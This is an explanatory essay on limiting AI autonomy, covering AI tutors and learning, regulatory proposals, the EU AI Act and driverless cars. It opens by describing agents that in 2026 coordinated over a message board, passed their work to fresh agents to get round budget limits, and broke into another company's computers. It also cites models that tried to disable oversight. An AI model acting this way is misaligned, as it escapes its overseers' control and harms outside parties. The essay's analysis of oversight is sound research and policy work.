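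People could not feasibly have approved each action at this scale. Reading 70,000 messages and files at one a minute takes about 1,170 hours, more than half a working year, and that leaves out everything the agents did without writing to each other. The system could have required human approval for only a few kinds of action, such as any contact with a computer outside the test. An automated monitor could also have raised the alarm just by detecting that agents were talking to each other at all, which is much easier than judging whether a particular message was harmful.

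Each agent had a limited computing budget, but this didn't limit how long the project as a whole could run. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that had created the message board handed its accumulated work to a fresh agent with more resources as its own budget ran down. The successor assigned jobs to others. The project continued after its first agent because the board served as a memory that OpenAI's limits didn't cover.

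Only a restriction on training would have addressed the motive. A predictor trained as LawZero proposes would have had no incentive to raise its score, but it also couldn't have taken the test, which measured how well agents attack software. A company has to run its agents to find out what they can do. LawZero's design might have helped as a guardrail that estimated, before each action, the probability of harm to an outsider. The estimated probability for breaking into another company's computers should have been well above any sensible threshold. But no such guardrail exists yet, and it would have been a target for agents skilled at deceiving automatic judges.

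### Low risk for want of ability

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

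METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It also got the impression, from examples left out of the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research, METR (2026) had also found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion.

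Other tests fit the view that deployed systems are limited by their ability. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it occasionally misread complicated instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure. METR thought the model probably couldn't reliably carry out cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks on its own.

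METR's judgement implies that limits on intelligence, one of LawZero's three components of agency, now do more to keep the risk low than limits on the other two. AI companies never meant to keep these limits, and they spend most of their money trying to remove them. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about ten times as long in a year.

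## Whether AI tools develop or weaken human ability

A restricted AI system leaves at least some of the thinking to its users, which supporters of such designs often count as a benefit in its own right. They expect people to become more capable when they use AI as an aid, and to forget how to do their work when they hand it to an agent.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that he had kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, for instance by finding information or plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do this preparation while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. He thought machines might eventually do most of the thinking better by themselves, and that the partnership before then could last 10 years or 500.

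Two years later Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, published *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He treated a person and their tools, language, methods and training as a single system, and he wanted to make that system better at solving complex problems. To show how much people depend on their tools, he tied a pencil to a brick and measured how much it slowed writing.

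By Engelbart's standard, a tool succeeds if people do better work while they have it. A tool can meet this standard and still leave people less able to work without it. For example, a driver who uses satellite navigation arrives sooner but may be unable to find the way without it.

Restricted-agency AI depends on people keeping their skills, because the person is part of the safety system. A programmer who approves an AI system's changes has to be able to spot a mistake without help from the system that made it. Losing many other skills to tools, such as doing long division by hand, hardly matters.

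### How a tutor holds back

An ordinary chatbot answers a learner's question, while a tutoring system is supposed to get the learner to answer it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, includes the instructions for two mathematics tutors that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. One of the exercises is to find the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0.

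"GPT Base" was close to an ordinary chatbot. Its prompt contained the exercise and told the model to act as a tutor and follow the student's instructions carefully. A student who asked for the answer usually got one.

"GPT Tutor" had much longer instructions. The model had to ask for the pupil's work so far and give no help until it had seen some. It then had to reveal as little as possible, adding more only if the pupil still struggled. It could never give the full solution, even if the pupil told it to ignore its instructions. It could confirm a correct answer, but if the pupil had reached that answer without guidance, it had to ask the pupil to explain it.

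Teachers also supplied the solution, 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0, the steps leading to it, and the mistakes pupils were likely to make. For example, if a pupil gave the slope of the original line as 2, the model was to warn that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope. GPT Base, which used GPT-4 without this help, was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to all 57 practice problems.

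The large developers now offer something similar to everyone. In 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Google added Guided Learning to Gemini, and Anthropic added a learning mode to Claude. All three ask the user questions and give help in stages. But they don't normally have a teacher's solution to the exercise, and the user can switch back to ordinary answers at any time.

This has little to do with restricting agency. GPT Base could only produce text and did nothing until somebody typed a message, so its affordances were about as limited as an oracle's. GPT Tutor, if anything, takes more initiative, since it requires pupils to show their work, controls how much it reveals and steers towards a result. Training a tutor on how much its pupils later learned would reward it for its effects on people, which consequence invariance forbids. The safest design by LawZero's standards may therefore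 not be the best one for learning.

### Better practice, worse exams

Bastani and colleagues tested both tutors in autumn 2023 at a high school in Turkey, with nearly a thousand pupils in about 50 classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. During practice, some classes had GPT Base, some had GPT Tutor, and the rest had only their books and notes. The practice and the exam both counted towards grades.

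The table adds the estimated effects to the average score of the classes without AI. A perfect score is 1.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% (0.137 / 0.284) and lowered exam scores by 17% (0.054 / 0.321). GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. With the usual margin of error, GPT Base's effect on exam scores could be a loss of anywhere from 3% to 30%, and GPT Tutor's could be anywhere from a 9% loss to a 7% gain.

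A rough calculation shows how a practice gain and an exam loss can go together. Suppose pupils with GPT Base copied a share *c* of their answers, of which 51% were right, and did as well as the other classes on the rest. Their practice score would then be

0.51*c* + 0.284(1 − *c*) = 0.421

which gives *c* ≈ 0.61. Suppose also that copying teaches nothing, and that doing all the practice oneself adds *L* to the exam score. The loss in the exam is then *cL* = 0.054, so *L* ≈ 0.09. These pupils would have copied about 60% of the answers and given up most of the nine points out of 100 that practice was worth. The calculation ignores partial marks, but the numbers are believable.

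There is also direct evidence that pupils copied. Those with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. Its arithmetic mistakes lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning mistakes did, although pupils who read the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic mistakes. Bastani and colleagues also found no sign that its faulty reasoning carried over to similar exam problems, so the pupils apparently hadn't absorbed even the wrong methods.

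Pupils with GPT Base didn't notice the harm to their learning, and pupils with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam when they hadn't. Enjoying an AI tool and feeling cleverer for using it is therefore poor evidence that the tool develops ability.

### Tutors that raised scores

Preventing harm is a modest achievement for a tutor, and other trials have found real gains.

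*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with good teaching in physics at Harvard, where students already spend class time solving problems together and getting feedback. Each of the 194 students took one lesson with the tutor and another in class; half started with the tutor and half with the class. According to KQED, the tutor used the same activities and feedback notes as the class and was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time.

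That is a striking result against a strong comparison group. But each student had only one lesson with the tutor, and the tests measured what they knew at the time rather than what they remembered at the end of term. Harvard physics students are also unusually good at teaching themselves.

A World Bank team ran a trial in Nigeria with 759 secondary pupils, some of whom practised English with Microsoft Copilot in after-school sessions led by teachers. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that these pupils scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those without AI on an unaided English test, and 0.21 higher on the school's regular exam. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of 0.2 would move an average pupil ahead of about 58% of the others. The regular exam result is more convincing because nobody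 designed that exam around the chatbot. However, part of the gain may have come from the extra hours of English with a teacher.

The best evidence on a study mode comes from Sierra Leone, where Google and its partner Fab AI enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. They randomly assigned some classes to ordinary teaching and the others to use Guided Learning in half of their lessons for eight weeks, with a target of 12 hours. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that the Guided Learning classes gained 0.258 standard deviations over ordinary teaching and that 69% of the pupils used the tool. The classes came from 12 schools in one district (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). Google was testing its own product, but the researchers registered their plan in advance, and the sample is large. The trial doesn't show how a pupil would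 use the same mode alone at home.

### Advising the teacher instead

A developer can also give the AI system to the teacher instead of the pupil. Tutor CoPilot suggests replies to a human tutor during an online lesson. *LLM Support for Tutors* reports a trial with roughly 900 tutors and 1,800 American schoolchildren, in which 66% of pupils passed the end-of-lesson test if their tutor had the system, compared with 62% otherwise. The gain was 9 percentage points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors and 7 for pupils of the least experienced. The system costs only about $20 per tutor per year, but the trial found no significant improvement in end-of-year exams.

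*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a study by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi with 165 pupils in five British schools. A Google model trained for teaching drafted every message, and a human tutor had to approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it, so the system was almost purely tool AI. Tutors approved 76.4% of the messages with no changes or only tiny ones, such as deleting an emoji. When they later reviewed their edits, they found five factual errors among 3,617 drafts, though that review wouldn't have caught errors in the messages they had approved unchanged.

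The most informative outcome was whether pupils could solve the first problem on the next topic without help. Those with the supervised AI did so 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those who got only a fixed written hint. The AI's lead over human tutors is uncertain, and the true difference could be anywhere from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned better ways of asking questions from the AI's drafts. Reviewing good drafts may therefore teach experts too, at least while they still read them.

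### Programmers who didn't learn the library

Most of the trials so far concern children and students, but *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested 52 programmers, nearly all with at least four years' experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that saw their code and could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

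The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, and they weren't significantly faster. (Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, but 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, which is the main thing people have to do when a machine writes the code. The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably how they learned.

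Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
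| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are far too small to rank, and nobody assigned people to them, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the people who asked only about concepts were able to learn while taking just two and a half minutes longer than those who handed all the work to the AI.

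The assistant in this trial was a chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people have to think about the task to work out what to ask a chatbot, and using an agent takes much less of that thinking. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

### Which features make the difference

It would be tidy if chatbots that give answers always harmed learning and tutors that withhold them always helped. The evidence doesn't support this.

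In their own trial, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some students could use ordinary ChatGPT, without tutoring instructions. They scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later. The later gain could be due to chance, and some students with AI broke the rules during the first test. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the first gain to 0.15. Still, the trial showed no sign of the harm that GPT Base did in Turkey.

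The most likely explanation is that most of these students asked the chatbot to explain things, whereas the Turkish pupils mostly asked for answers. Among the students who used AI, 61% only worked with it, 27% also had it do some of the work, and 9% only had it do the work. The last group's essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. A week later, writing without AI, they did slightly worse than students who had never had it. This group had only about six students, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but the pattern is the same as in Turkey.

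Contractor and Reyes also collected six experiments in which all the learners had the same AI tool and the researchers steered some of them towards using it as an aid. The table shows how much better the steered learners did than the others on a later test.

| How the researchers steered learners | Advantage (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| A structured sequence of prompts | 0.78 |
| Written guidance on using AI | 0.22 |
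| Instructions to the AI to withhold answers (Turkey) | 0.18 |
| A requirement to take notes | 0.13 to 0.14 |
| A programming tutor that gives help in steps | No detectable difference |
| Written guidance, in a different trial | None |

The largest effect comes from a trial with only 95 students. The programming tutor is the most useful exception because it resembles GPT Tutor. Students in Munich did better on a Java exercise with either this tutor or ChatGPT, but neither group learned more than students without AI. So withholding answers isn't always necessary or sufficient.

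In the successful cases, learners still did the part of the work they were meant to learn. They made an attempt, took notes, or asked why something was true. Giving the tutor a correct solution to follow probably also matters, since a hint based on a wrong solution is worse than no hint. The Turkish trial can't separate these effects, because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the teachers' solutions. A third version with the solutions but no restriction on giving answers would have separated them.

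A more capable model doesn't seem to help people learn more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no significant difference between model versions, perhaps because teaching a first-year course rarely requires the stronger one. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of AI and human skills, notes that in professional tasks with AI agents, people who clarified the goal scored higher, but people who just exchanged more messages did not.

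Across 14 other trials, Contractor and Reyes put the average gain on unaided tests at 0.19 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.08 to 0.29, but overall averages hide large differences between studies. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated review of AI in mathematics teaching, includes one study of 60 pupils with an effect of 1.62 and another of 86 pupils with an effect of −0.40. Effects above one standard deviation are rare in education, and one from a study of 60 pupils is more likely to come from chance or a flaw in the design than from a real improvement of that size.

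### Skills people already have

There is much less evidence on whether AI tools cause people to lose skills they already have than on whether they keep people from acquiring them. The most direct evidence of loss is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which followed doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted the system and in 22.4% afterwards.

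That would be a serious loss of skill after a few months' use. But nobody randomised the clinics, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed in the meantime. The result is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it doesn't support much beyond that.

Aviation regulators raised the same concern earlier. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2013 warning in which the US Federal Aviation Administration, concerned about overreliance on autopilots, recommended that pilots fly by hand more often.

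Other professionals seem to have gained skill from AI tools. Contractor and Reyes mention evidence that customer-support staff learned from their AI assistant. They also mention a 2026 trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. This difference makes sense if people need to know the job already to see what is good about a draft. It is discouraging for beginners, who also tend to get the largest boost while using the tool and so have the most reason to rely on it.

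### What a few weeks can't show

Most of these trials lasted between an hour and a term, and many tested people on the same day. None of them would show a skill fading over two years, or an advantage that builds slowly, as when a pupil who understands algebra finds physics easier.

Trials also tend to fix how much time participants spend. In the American essay experiment, everyone had the same 35 minutes and little else to do, so students who saved time on writing spent it on reading. At home they might well have spent it on something more fun. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) instead used millions of records from a commercial mathematics platform, covering nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems they couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced both study time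 and the knowledge that study builds. Because the study wasn't an experiment, it can't rule out other causes, but it covers ordinary habits over a longer period than any trial has.

The models in the trials are also old. GPT Base got half of its answers wrong in 2023, and a current model would get almost all of those school problems right. Pupils who copied its answers would then have nearly perfect practice scores and even less reason to suspect that anything was wrong. Pupils who wanted explanations would get better ones, so the gap between the two groups would probably grow.

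Trials also cannot settle which skills are worth keeping. Licklider would gladly have given up plotting graphs by hand. A programmer who never learns Trio loses little if agents write all the code and other checks catch the mistakes, as those checks mostly did when Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun. The loss is more serious when a restricted design relies on a person to catch the machine's mistakes.

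### With the answer one click away

A tutor that makes people work through problems has to compete with chatbots that just give them the answer. The trials mostly avoided this problem. In the Turkish trial, a teacher and a member of staff watched every class that used AI to make sure pupils used only the assigned tutor. The restriction worked well under those conditions. Pupils exchanged more messages with the restricted GPT Tutor than with GPT Base, and as the sessions went on they more often asked for help or tried the problem themselves, but they had no other chatbot to turn to. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a university's own AI tutor, acknowledges that its students can already get generated text elsewhere.

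Even well-designed questions try people's patience. In the British trial, 44.3% of the human tutors' edits changed the pace of the conversation to avoid exasperating the pupil. One tutor described the AI probing further into an answer that was already right, when the child only wanted to know, "Can I go now?" A child working at home can simply leave. Using AI may also make people less willing to struggle. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people who had received AI help gave up sooner on later tasks without it.

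Suppose a school recommends a study mode that raises scores by 0.26 standard deviations among pupils who keep using it, roughly the gain in Sierra Leone. The rest switch to ordinary answers and lose 0.19, as pupils using GPT Base did in Turkey. The average score rises only if more than about 42% of pupils (0.19 / (0.26 + 0.19)) keep using the study mode. This estimate is crude because it combines two very different trials. The pupils who keep using the mode would probably be the more motivated ones, so the average could rise while weaker pupils fall further behind.

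Telling people to use AI responsibly is unlikely to be enough. In one of the six steering experiments, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT, but their exam scores didn't improve. Contractor and Reyes point out that a student who cares only about the grade for an essay has a strong incentive to let the chatbot write it. Students doing homework are like the customers Gwern describes, who want results more than advice.

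Schools can change that incentive by setting exams without AI that count towards grades. A pupil who expects such an exam has a reason to choose the tutor over the chatbot, if the pupil realises that the tutor is the one that helps. Most employers have no equivalent test. They pay for working software or a finished contract, and seldom find out what their staff could do without AI. A company that relies on people to catch its AI system's mistakes would have to pay them to practise without it, as airlines pay pilots to train in simulators.

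## Rules and proposals that would limit autonomy

A company that pays its staff to stay skilled at checking AI has higher costs than a rival that lets the AI run unchecked. Most other restrictions on agency also add costs, so a company that adopts them when its rivals do not may lose customers.

Suppose two companies sell AI agents, and each can either require human approval of risky actions or drop the requirement. If both keep it, each earns 10. If only one drops it, that company earns 12 and the other earns 4. If both drop it, each earns 6, because accidents scare customers away. Whatever its rival does, a company earns 2 more by dropping the requirement, although both would be better off if both kept it. A fine removes this incentive if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than 2. If regulators catch one violation in four, the fine has to be above 8.

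A rule limiting AI autonomy only works if an outsider can tell when someone has broken it. The main proposals set quite different limits, and some are much easier to check than others.

### Code that nobody approved

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, grades systems on five levels by how much the language model controls what a program does. The levels might look like this in a hospital.

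| Level | What the model controls | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The program displays the model's summary of a ward report |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | A message goes to the pharmacy or the laboratory |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | The model searches the laboratory records for one infection |
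| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | The model keeps searching and messaging staff until it has found the source |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself | The model writes a new program that changes the rota, and runs it |

Mitchell and her colleagues oppose only the last level, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block all communication with outsiders. A system that writes its own code can add functions that the developers left out.

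They based this view on descriptions of agents from research, news reports and marketing, which they used to judge how more autonomy would affect 14 values. In their judgment, it could improve or reduce efficiency and helpfulness, but would worsen privacy, security and safety. This is a structured argument, not a measurement, so it can't show how much the risk rises from one level of autonomy to the next.

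The line is also hard to apply. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, so whether they are permitted depends on how a regulator reads "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a sandbox is permitted as long as the sandbox contains it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had started out in sandboxes. A regulator would therefore have to judge the sandbox's strength as well as the agent's design. Even without writing any code, a multi-step agent with access to a bank account could empty it.

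Mitchell and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that people seldom distinguish between levels of agent. Mitchell and colleagues consider this a confusion that their scale should clear up. The second is that fully autonomous systems could teach us about human intelligence, make up for human error, and help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that even an artificial general intelligence should remain under some human control. This doesn't really answer the objection, because they don't show that a system under such control would still provide these benefits.

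The historical example is more persuasive. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only by comparing different warning systems. But a manager who has only the machine's own explanation is in a much weaker position than those people, who had independent instruments to consult.

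### Certificates for a level of autonomy

Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, from the user as operator to the user as observer, and don't propose banning any of them. At the observer level, the user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene. They think the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in closed environments and on tasks so complex that people would introduce errors the agent would have avoided.

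One proposal is to issue autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent never exceeds the level claimed. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. Each certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment, so the developer would have to apply again to give the agent access to a new database.

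To find an agent's level, testers would first have it attempt a set of tasks with no help. If it reached the required success rate, they would class it as level 5. If not, they would repeat the test with a user who only gives approvals, then with one who also offers advice, and so on until it succeeded. An agent that can't proceed without approval would correctly fail the first round. The test takes a lot of work, since identifying a level 1 agent requires five rounds.

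Two details would matter a great deal in a law. First, Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system, so an agent that consulted a second agent at every step could receive a low autonomy level even if no person was involved. Lawmakers would have to specify a human user. Second, a lower level doesn't always mean lower risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money by itself poses risks similar to those of an agent that needs no approval.

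The terms are not settled either. Lassiter and Bent compare Feng and colleagues' scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues. In the earlier scale, the *AI* is the consultant and acts only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale, the *user* is the consultant and the agent leads the work. A rule that permitted "consultant-level" systems would therefore mean nearly opposite things under the two scales. Feng and colleagues' version is gaining some use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, adopts it and requires stricter governance at higher levels.

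### Systems that choose their own objectives

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale with three levels. Level 1 systems achieve the objectives they are given, level 2 systems also adapt to changes in their environment, and level 3 systems can develop their own objectives. The paper defines a fully autonomous system as one at level 3 that has no responsible human oversight.

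Their 12 arguments range from human extinction and reward hacking to job losses and blind trust. Several concern AI systems whose goals differ from the ones people intended. They cite experiments in which advanced models tried to disable oversight when strongly encouraged to pursue a goal. Other arguments have little to do with autonomy. A biased recruitment system, for example, harms applicants even if a person signs every rejection letter.

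They also point to a chart showing that AI incidents reported in the media stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose to more than 600 after the release of ChatGPT. This is weak evidence about autonomy, because users and press coverage also grew at the same time, and ChatGPT could at first only answer questions.

They have better replies to some of the objections. They answer the claim that a truly autonomous AI would be ethical by pointing out that humans are autonomous and still start wars. They answer the claim that a machine can't change its final goal by saying that experiments already suggest it can. When critics call human involvement a bottleneck, they reply that removing people would leave those people with no meaningful contribution to make. That is a reason to value work, but it doesn't show that human involvement isn't a bottleneck.

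Adewumi and colleagues deliberately let developers and others decide what responsible oversight means in each case, which is the biggest gap in their proposal. A developer under competitive pressure could satisfy that requirement with almost anything. And since nobody intends implicit agency, a developer could sincerely report a system as level 2 even though training had given it objectives of its own.

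### Keeping three properties apart

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, sets out the most detailed plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the worst dangers arise when one system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let developers build systems with one or two of these properties, with more care for those that have two, but would bar systems with all three.

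The table applies the four proposals to a driverless taxi and to a coding agent that works overnight.

| Proposal | What it grades | Driverless taxi | Overnight coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Control over the program | Permitted, if it doesn't write its own code | Permitted only while its constraints hold |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | About level 5 | Level 4 or 5 |
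| Adewumi and colleagues | Who sets the objectives | Level 2 | Level 2, unless it changes its goal |
| Aguirre | Autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Autonomous but narrow | Close to having all three |

Aguirre's placement of the taxi seems the most sensible. Feng and colleagues' scale accurately gives it the highest level of autonomy, but that rating gives little indication of how much damage the taxi could do.

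His quickest measure is strict liability for developers of systems with all three properties. They would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless, unless they showed that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Suppose an agent would earn its developer $5 million but has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of harm, an expected harm of $10 million. If victims can prove fault in only one case out of five, the developer expects to pay $2 million, so it releases the agent. Strict liability would raise the expected payment to $10 million, so the developer would not release it.

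This fails if the developer can't pay. A company worth $100 million can lose no more than that, so its expected payment is back to $2 million. Aguirre would therefore make all the companies involved jointly liable, hold executives personally responsible in some cases, and let judges order a halt. He accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent very large harms, and wants licences that require more proof of safety as systems become more capable.

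He would also cap computing power, starting with limits of 10²⁷ total operations for the computation behind any model's output, which was more than any system had used at the time, and 10²⁰ operations per second when a model runs. Few companies can make the necessary chips, and the chips could have built-in security that confirms their location, limits which other chips they connect to, and stops them when a licence expires. This is the easiest of the proposed limits to check, because an inspector can count chips without knowing what is happening inside a model.

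Computation is only a rough proxy for danger. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general systems improved at that rate, the cap would have to fall about a hundredfold in five years, to roughly 10²⁵, to stay as strict.

Aguirre also admits in a note that the three properties are hard to separate. Pushing one of them very far tends to increase the others, and it may be difficult to build a highly capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. This is a serious problem for his exemption for passive systems, since any customer could run a passive model in a loop. He suggests training models to plan poorly, or to avoid questions about what to do, but the first would make them less useful and the second might be easy to get around.

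### What became of humanist superintelligence

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced that Microsoft's AI division, which he runs, would build very advanced systems that always serve people. They would tend to specialise in particular fields, with "real restrictions on autonomy". His main example was a medical system that solved 85% of a medical journal's difficult diagnostic cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. He expected specialised systems to be easier to control, but acknowledged a collective action problem, because developers of less safe systems might be able to move faster.

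Microsoft had just been freed from restrictions in its earlier agreement with OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), the agreement had barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence alone and had capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation". Although it was a commercial term and not a safety measure, the cap shows that a computing limit can constrain even a very large company, and how much that company will want it removed. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), the announcement was a sign that Microsoft wanted to catch up in the race.

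Microsoft AI has kept the name more consistently than the specialisation. In June 2026, its *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) presented seven new models under the same name, including a general reasoning model and a coding model. It also promised that customers could train their own agents by reinforcement learning on their companies' tasks. A planned health model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, is closer to the original idea. The presentation mentioned watermarks and protection against voice cloning but no restriction on autonomy.

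In September, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page document on keeping people in control that is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The code sets limits on the behaviour of Microsoft's in-house models (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

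Abhijith (2026) observed in *Really, really nervous* that by November, Suleyman was describing AI that improves AI as a dangerous capability while Microsoft was adding agents to Windows 11. These positions aren't strictly contradictory, since an agent that tidies a user's files is not redesigning itself. But the code binds only Microsoft, which can rewrite it whenever competition makes it inconvenient.

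### The EU's oversight duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring, border control and deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

The developer of a system that ranks patients in an emergency department, for example, must design it so that the responsible nurse can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its rankings correctly, overrule them, and stop the system safely. The developer must also enable the nurse to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Under a separate article, the hospital must assign oversight of the system to someone with the necessary training, authority and support.

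The law requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a person doesn't have to approve every ranking. This flexibility is sensible in an emergency department, where waiting for approval could be fatal, but it makes violations harder to identify. An inspector can check that there is a stop button and a training course, but finding out whether the nurse notices bad rankings takes an experiment like the one with the radiologists.

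The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Two people who each catch 60% of false matches will together catch 84% if their errors are independent, but the second check adds much less if both tend to be misled by the same photographs.

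The EU has postponed Article 14, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or ranking patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The first of these duties will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Even then, the article will not cover most coding agents, because writing software is not on the list of high-risk uses.

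### A licence to drive

Driverless cars show how a government can permit much autonomy in a narrow field. The industry's standard scale, SAE J3016, distinguishes cars whose driver must supervise constantly from cars that need no driver under specified conditions, such as certain roads and weather. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites the scale as an example of how graded levels can support regulation.

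Waymo, the company with the best-known driverless taxis, gives more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that the cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but a moderate error in the comparison wouldn't reverse such a large difference.

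On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

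The cars can have a good average record and still have a dangerous fault on closed freeways, because those make up a tiny share of the 270 million miles. California could withdraw permission for one type of road without banning the cars or tolerating the fault, and everyone could see whether the company obeyed.

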